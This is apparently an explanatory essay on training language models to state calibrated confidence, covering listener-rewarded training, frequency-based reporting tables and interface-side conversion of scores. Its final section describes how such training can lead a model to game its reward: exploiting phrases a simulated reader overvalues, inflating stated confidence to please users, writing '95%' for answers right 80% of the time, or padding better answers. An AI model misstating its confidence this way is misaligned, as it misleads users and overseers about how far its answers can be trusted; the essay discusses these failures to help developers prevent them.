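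Their training has two stages. The first gives the model some ability to express doubt. The model writes several paragraphs for the same request, and another model merges them into one that states confidence in each claim according to how often it appears. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% another, the merged paragraph might include both names with those percentages. The researchers then train the original model on the merged paragraphs.

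In the second stage, the model writes a new paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to answer a related question. The reader consists of two language models, one that lists the possible answers in the paragraph and one that gives each a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

Suppose a paragraph discusses two diagnoses, and the first is correct in 60% of such cases. If the text leads the reader to assign them probabilities of 60% and 40%, the average reward is −0.67. If it leads the reader to assign 90% and 10%, the average falls to −0.98. The model cannot gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer, because the logarithmic score applies to all the possible answers at once and a wrong answer would leave less probability for the correct one.

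Band and colleagues then tested the model, a version of Llama 2 7B, on crowdworkers, whom they told to ignore what they already knew. People who read the model's text made much better calibrated forecasts than people who read text from a version trained only to be accurate, and they were right at least as often. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies, though those tests used only simulated readers. Llama 2 is an old model, but this is still unusually direct evidence that training can improve people's estimates.

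The experiment is less useful for choosing a format, because the trained model often wrote phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence", and a simulated reader can copy the number. Band's group acknowledges that many of the statements were unambiguous and suggests that future work compare how people and models interpret vaguer ones.

Later methods have used simulated listeners in other ways. According to Ulmer and colleagues, one of these methods, LACIE, builds training examples from how sure a speaker model sounds, whether a listener model accepts its answer, and whether the answer is right. Acceptance is a cruder signal than a forecast, because a listener may accept an answer whether the confidence is 80% or 95%.

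*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model to predict which image people will prefer and to explain its choice. The reward increases as the explanation raises a listener's probability for the correct image above 50%. This improved accuracy, but a linear reward encourages exaggeration. If a choice between two images has a 70% chance of being right, an explanation that makes the listener certain of it receives two and a half times the average reward of one that leaves the listener at 70%.

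*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for differences in how readers interpret the same words. It describes each hedging phrase by the average probability it conveys and by how widely interpretations vary. The system estimates how sure an answer sounds, corrects the average using past results, finds phrases with a similar average and spread, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. But the interpretations came from language models, so their spread may not match the disagreement among people.

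Yeh's group corrects the average but not the spread, on the grounds that the spread has no natural target. But when the goal is to inform readers, the natural target is zero spread, because the reader-error formula adds the variance of people's estimates directly to their error. Of two phrases with the right average, the one that people interpret more consistently is therefore better.

### What training for frequencies would need

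No published method seems to train models to state their confidence as frequencies. The numerical methods in the survey by Ulmer's group typically use a scale of 0 to 1 or 1 to 100. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) draws on research about natural frequencies, but it studies how models reason about Bayesian problems.

Frequencies are harder to train for than percentages because a count is a claim about past cases. A model that learns from sentences such as "Of 150 similar answers, 96 were right" could easily start producing believable but made-up counts. Even if it memorized its actual record of right and wrong answers, that record would describe an earlier version, because training changes the model.

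The record therefore has to stay outside the model, in a table that the developer fills in after training. It should list results by both confidence and topic. Part of such a table might look like this:

| Answers given at 75% to 85% confidence | Checked | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 2,000 | 1,600 (80%) |
| Tax | 150 | 96 (64%) |
| Inheritance tax | 12 | 6 (50%) |

The developer also needs a rule for choosing the reference class, since each answer belongs to many groups. A simple rule is to use the narrowest topic with at least 100 checked answers, which keeps the margin of error to about ten percentage points. For a question about inheritance tax, the model would say, "Of 150 tax questions that I answered with about this much confidence, I got 96 right." The developer should fix the rule before seeing the results, to avoid picking the most flattering group. If no group is suitable,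 the model should give a rough percentage, labelled as untested.

Filling the table with 100 answers per cell would require 50,000 checked answers for ten confidence levels and 50 topics, and the developer would have to repeat the work for each new version of the model. Three levels and 20 topics would require only 6,000, but each cell's count would then cover a wider mix of questions.

Nested counts need a separate rule because they help explain warnings but add nothing when a chatbot states its confidence in one answer. A model could learn when to use them from examples of both kinds of message. For warnings, a program could generate practice problems and check the arithmetic. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 payments are fraudulent, and a detector flags 18 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. The program would check that the groups add up to 1,000 and that the model's output states that 18 of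 the 67 flags, or 27%, are correct. The reward could also depend on how accurately a reader estimates the chance that a flag is right, because people may not follow the arithmetic even when it is correct.

### Letting the interface convert the number

A developer can avoid most of this training by having the model produce only a number and leaving the wording to the interface. The software would adjust the number using past results, then display it as a percentage, a count or a word. The number doesn't have to come from the model's own text. In the experiments by Damani's group, a second model trained only to judge the first one's answers had a calibration error of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on the other sets, only slightly worse than the model trained with the Brier penalty.

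This makes the format easy to change and test. If readers take "likely" to mean 72%, the developer can correct one line in a table without retraining the model. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* points out that numerical output would also let software choose words based on how each user interprets them. For counts, the interface can read the current record directly, which reduces the risk of invented figures.

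A confidence label beside an answer can contradict the answer's own wording. If the model writes "The bridge certainly opened in 1932" and the interface adds "60% sure", the reader has to decide which to believe. The label also can't show which of the answer's claims are doubtful, and it may get lost when someone copies the text into an email. A rewriting step like the one Yeh and colleagues use can remove contradictions between the wording and the label. But it takes another call to a model, and that model might change the facts as well as the hedges.

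The two approaches can be combined. A developer could train the model to attach a hidden confidence score to each doubtful claim and leave out its own hedging words. The interface would then insert a matching phrase or percentage into the sentence. This would keep the conversion consistent while still marking individual claims. It would work best for short factual claims, because doubt about a whole line of argument is hard to attach to one sentence.

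### Where reader-based training can go wrong

Simulated readers may not interpret text as people do. To get closer to human judgement, Tao and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 10,000 hedged sentences and trained a small model to predict how sure a sentence sounds. Its typical error was about 7 percentage points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly. The small model takes very little compute to run, so a developer could use it as a simulated reader during training.

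Even so, it would underestimate how much people disagree. To remove careless answers, Tao's group discarded ratings that were far from the average for each level of confidence, which left 12,762 of the 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings were probably sincere. The researchers note that both 30% and 70% are reasonable interpretations of "I believe the answer is apple."

Belem and colleagues found in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) that language models' own knowledge of a subject also affects how they interpret hedges. A simulated reader could therefore use its own knowledge to make a good forecast from a badly worded answer, and the training would reward the bad wording.

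A correct estimate of what a phrase means also doesn't always predict what people will do. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 68% of the time after "It is likely it's" but only 24% of the time after "It is probable it's", although health studies have found that people give the two words almost the same probability on average. The samples were small, but chance would not easily explain such a large gap.

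Training can make such errors worse, because the model learns to use any phrase that the simulated reader overvalues. Band and colleagues limited this by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. Developers could also collect new estimates from people during training, use them to update the simulated reader, and keep a separate group for the final test.

Users create another problem when they reward confident answers. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that such models score plain statements higher and give hedged ones negative scores. People often make these choices without knowing which answer is right, so they can mistake confidence for quality.

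A small preference for confidence can undo some of the calibration training. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of a × q to the reward used by Damani's group, where q is the model's stated confidence, because users like higher confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward becomes p² − (q − p)² + aq, which is highest when q = p + a/2. With a bonus of 0.2 points at full confidence, the model does best by stating 70% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Developers can reduce this bias by removing expressions of confidence before people compare answers, then scoring the confidence separately against whether each answer was right.

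A model may also learn to misstate its confidence because doing so leads readers to the right number. Suppose users distrust a chatbot and subtract 15 percentage points from any figure it gives. If the reward depends only on their estimates, the model will learn to write "95%" for answers that are right 80% of the time. Most users will then arrive at 80%, but the stated figure is false, and anyone who takes it at face value will be too confident. To prevent this, the reward should score the stated figure as well as the reader's estimate. If the two still differ, the developer knows that users distrust the figure, and showing them how accurate the chatbot has been is a better response than exaggerating.

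In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers. A model rewarded based on readers' estimates could also learn to write more about its better answers instead of stating its confidence clearly. Developers can test whether length raises readers' estimates by showing people short and long versions of an answer with the same stated confidence.
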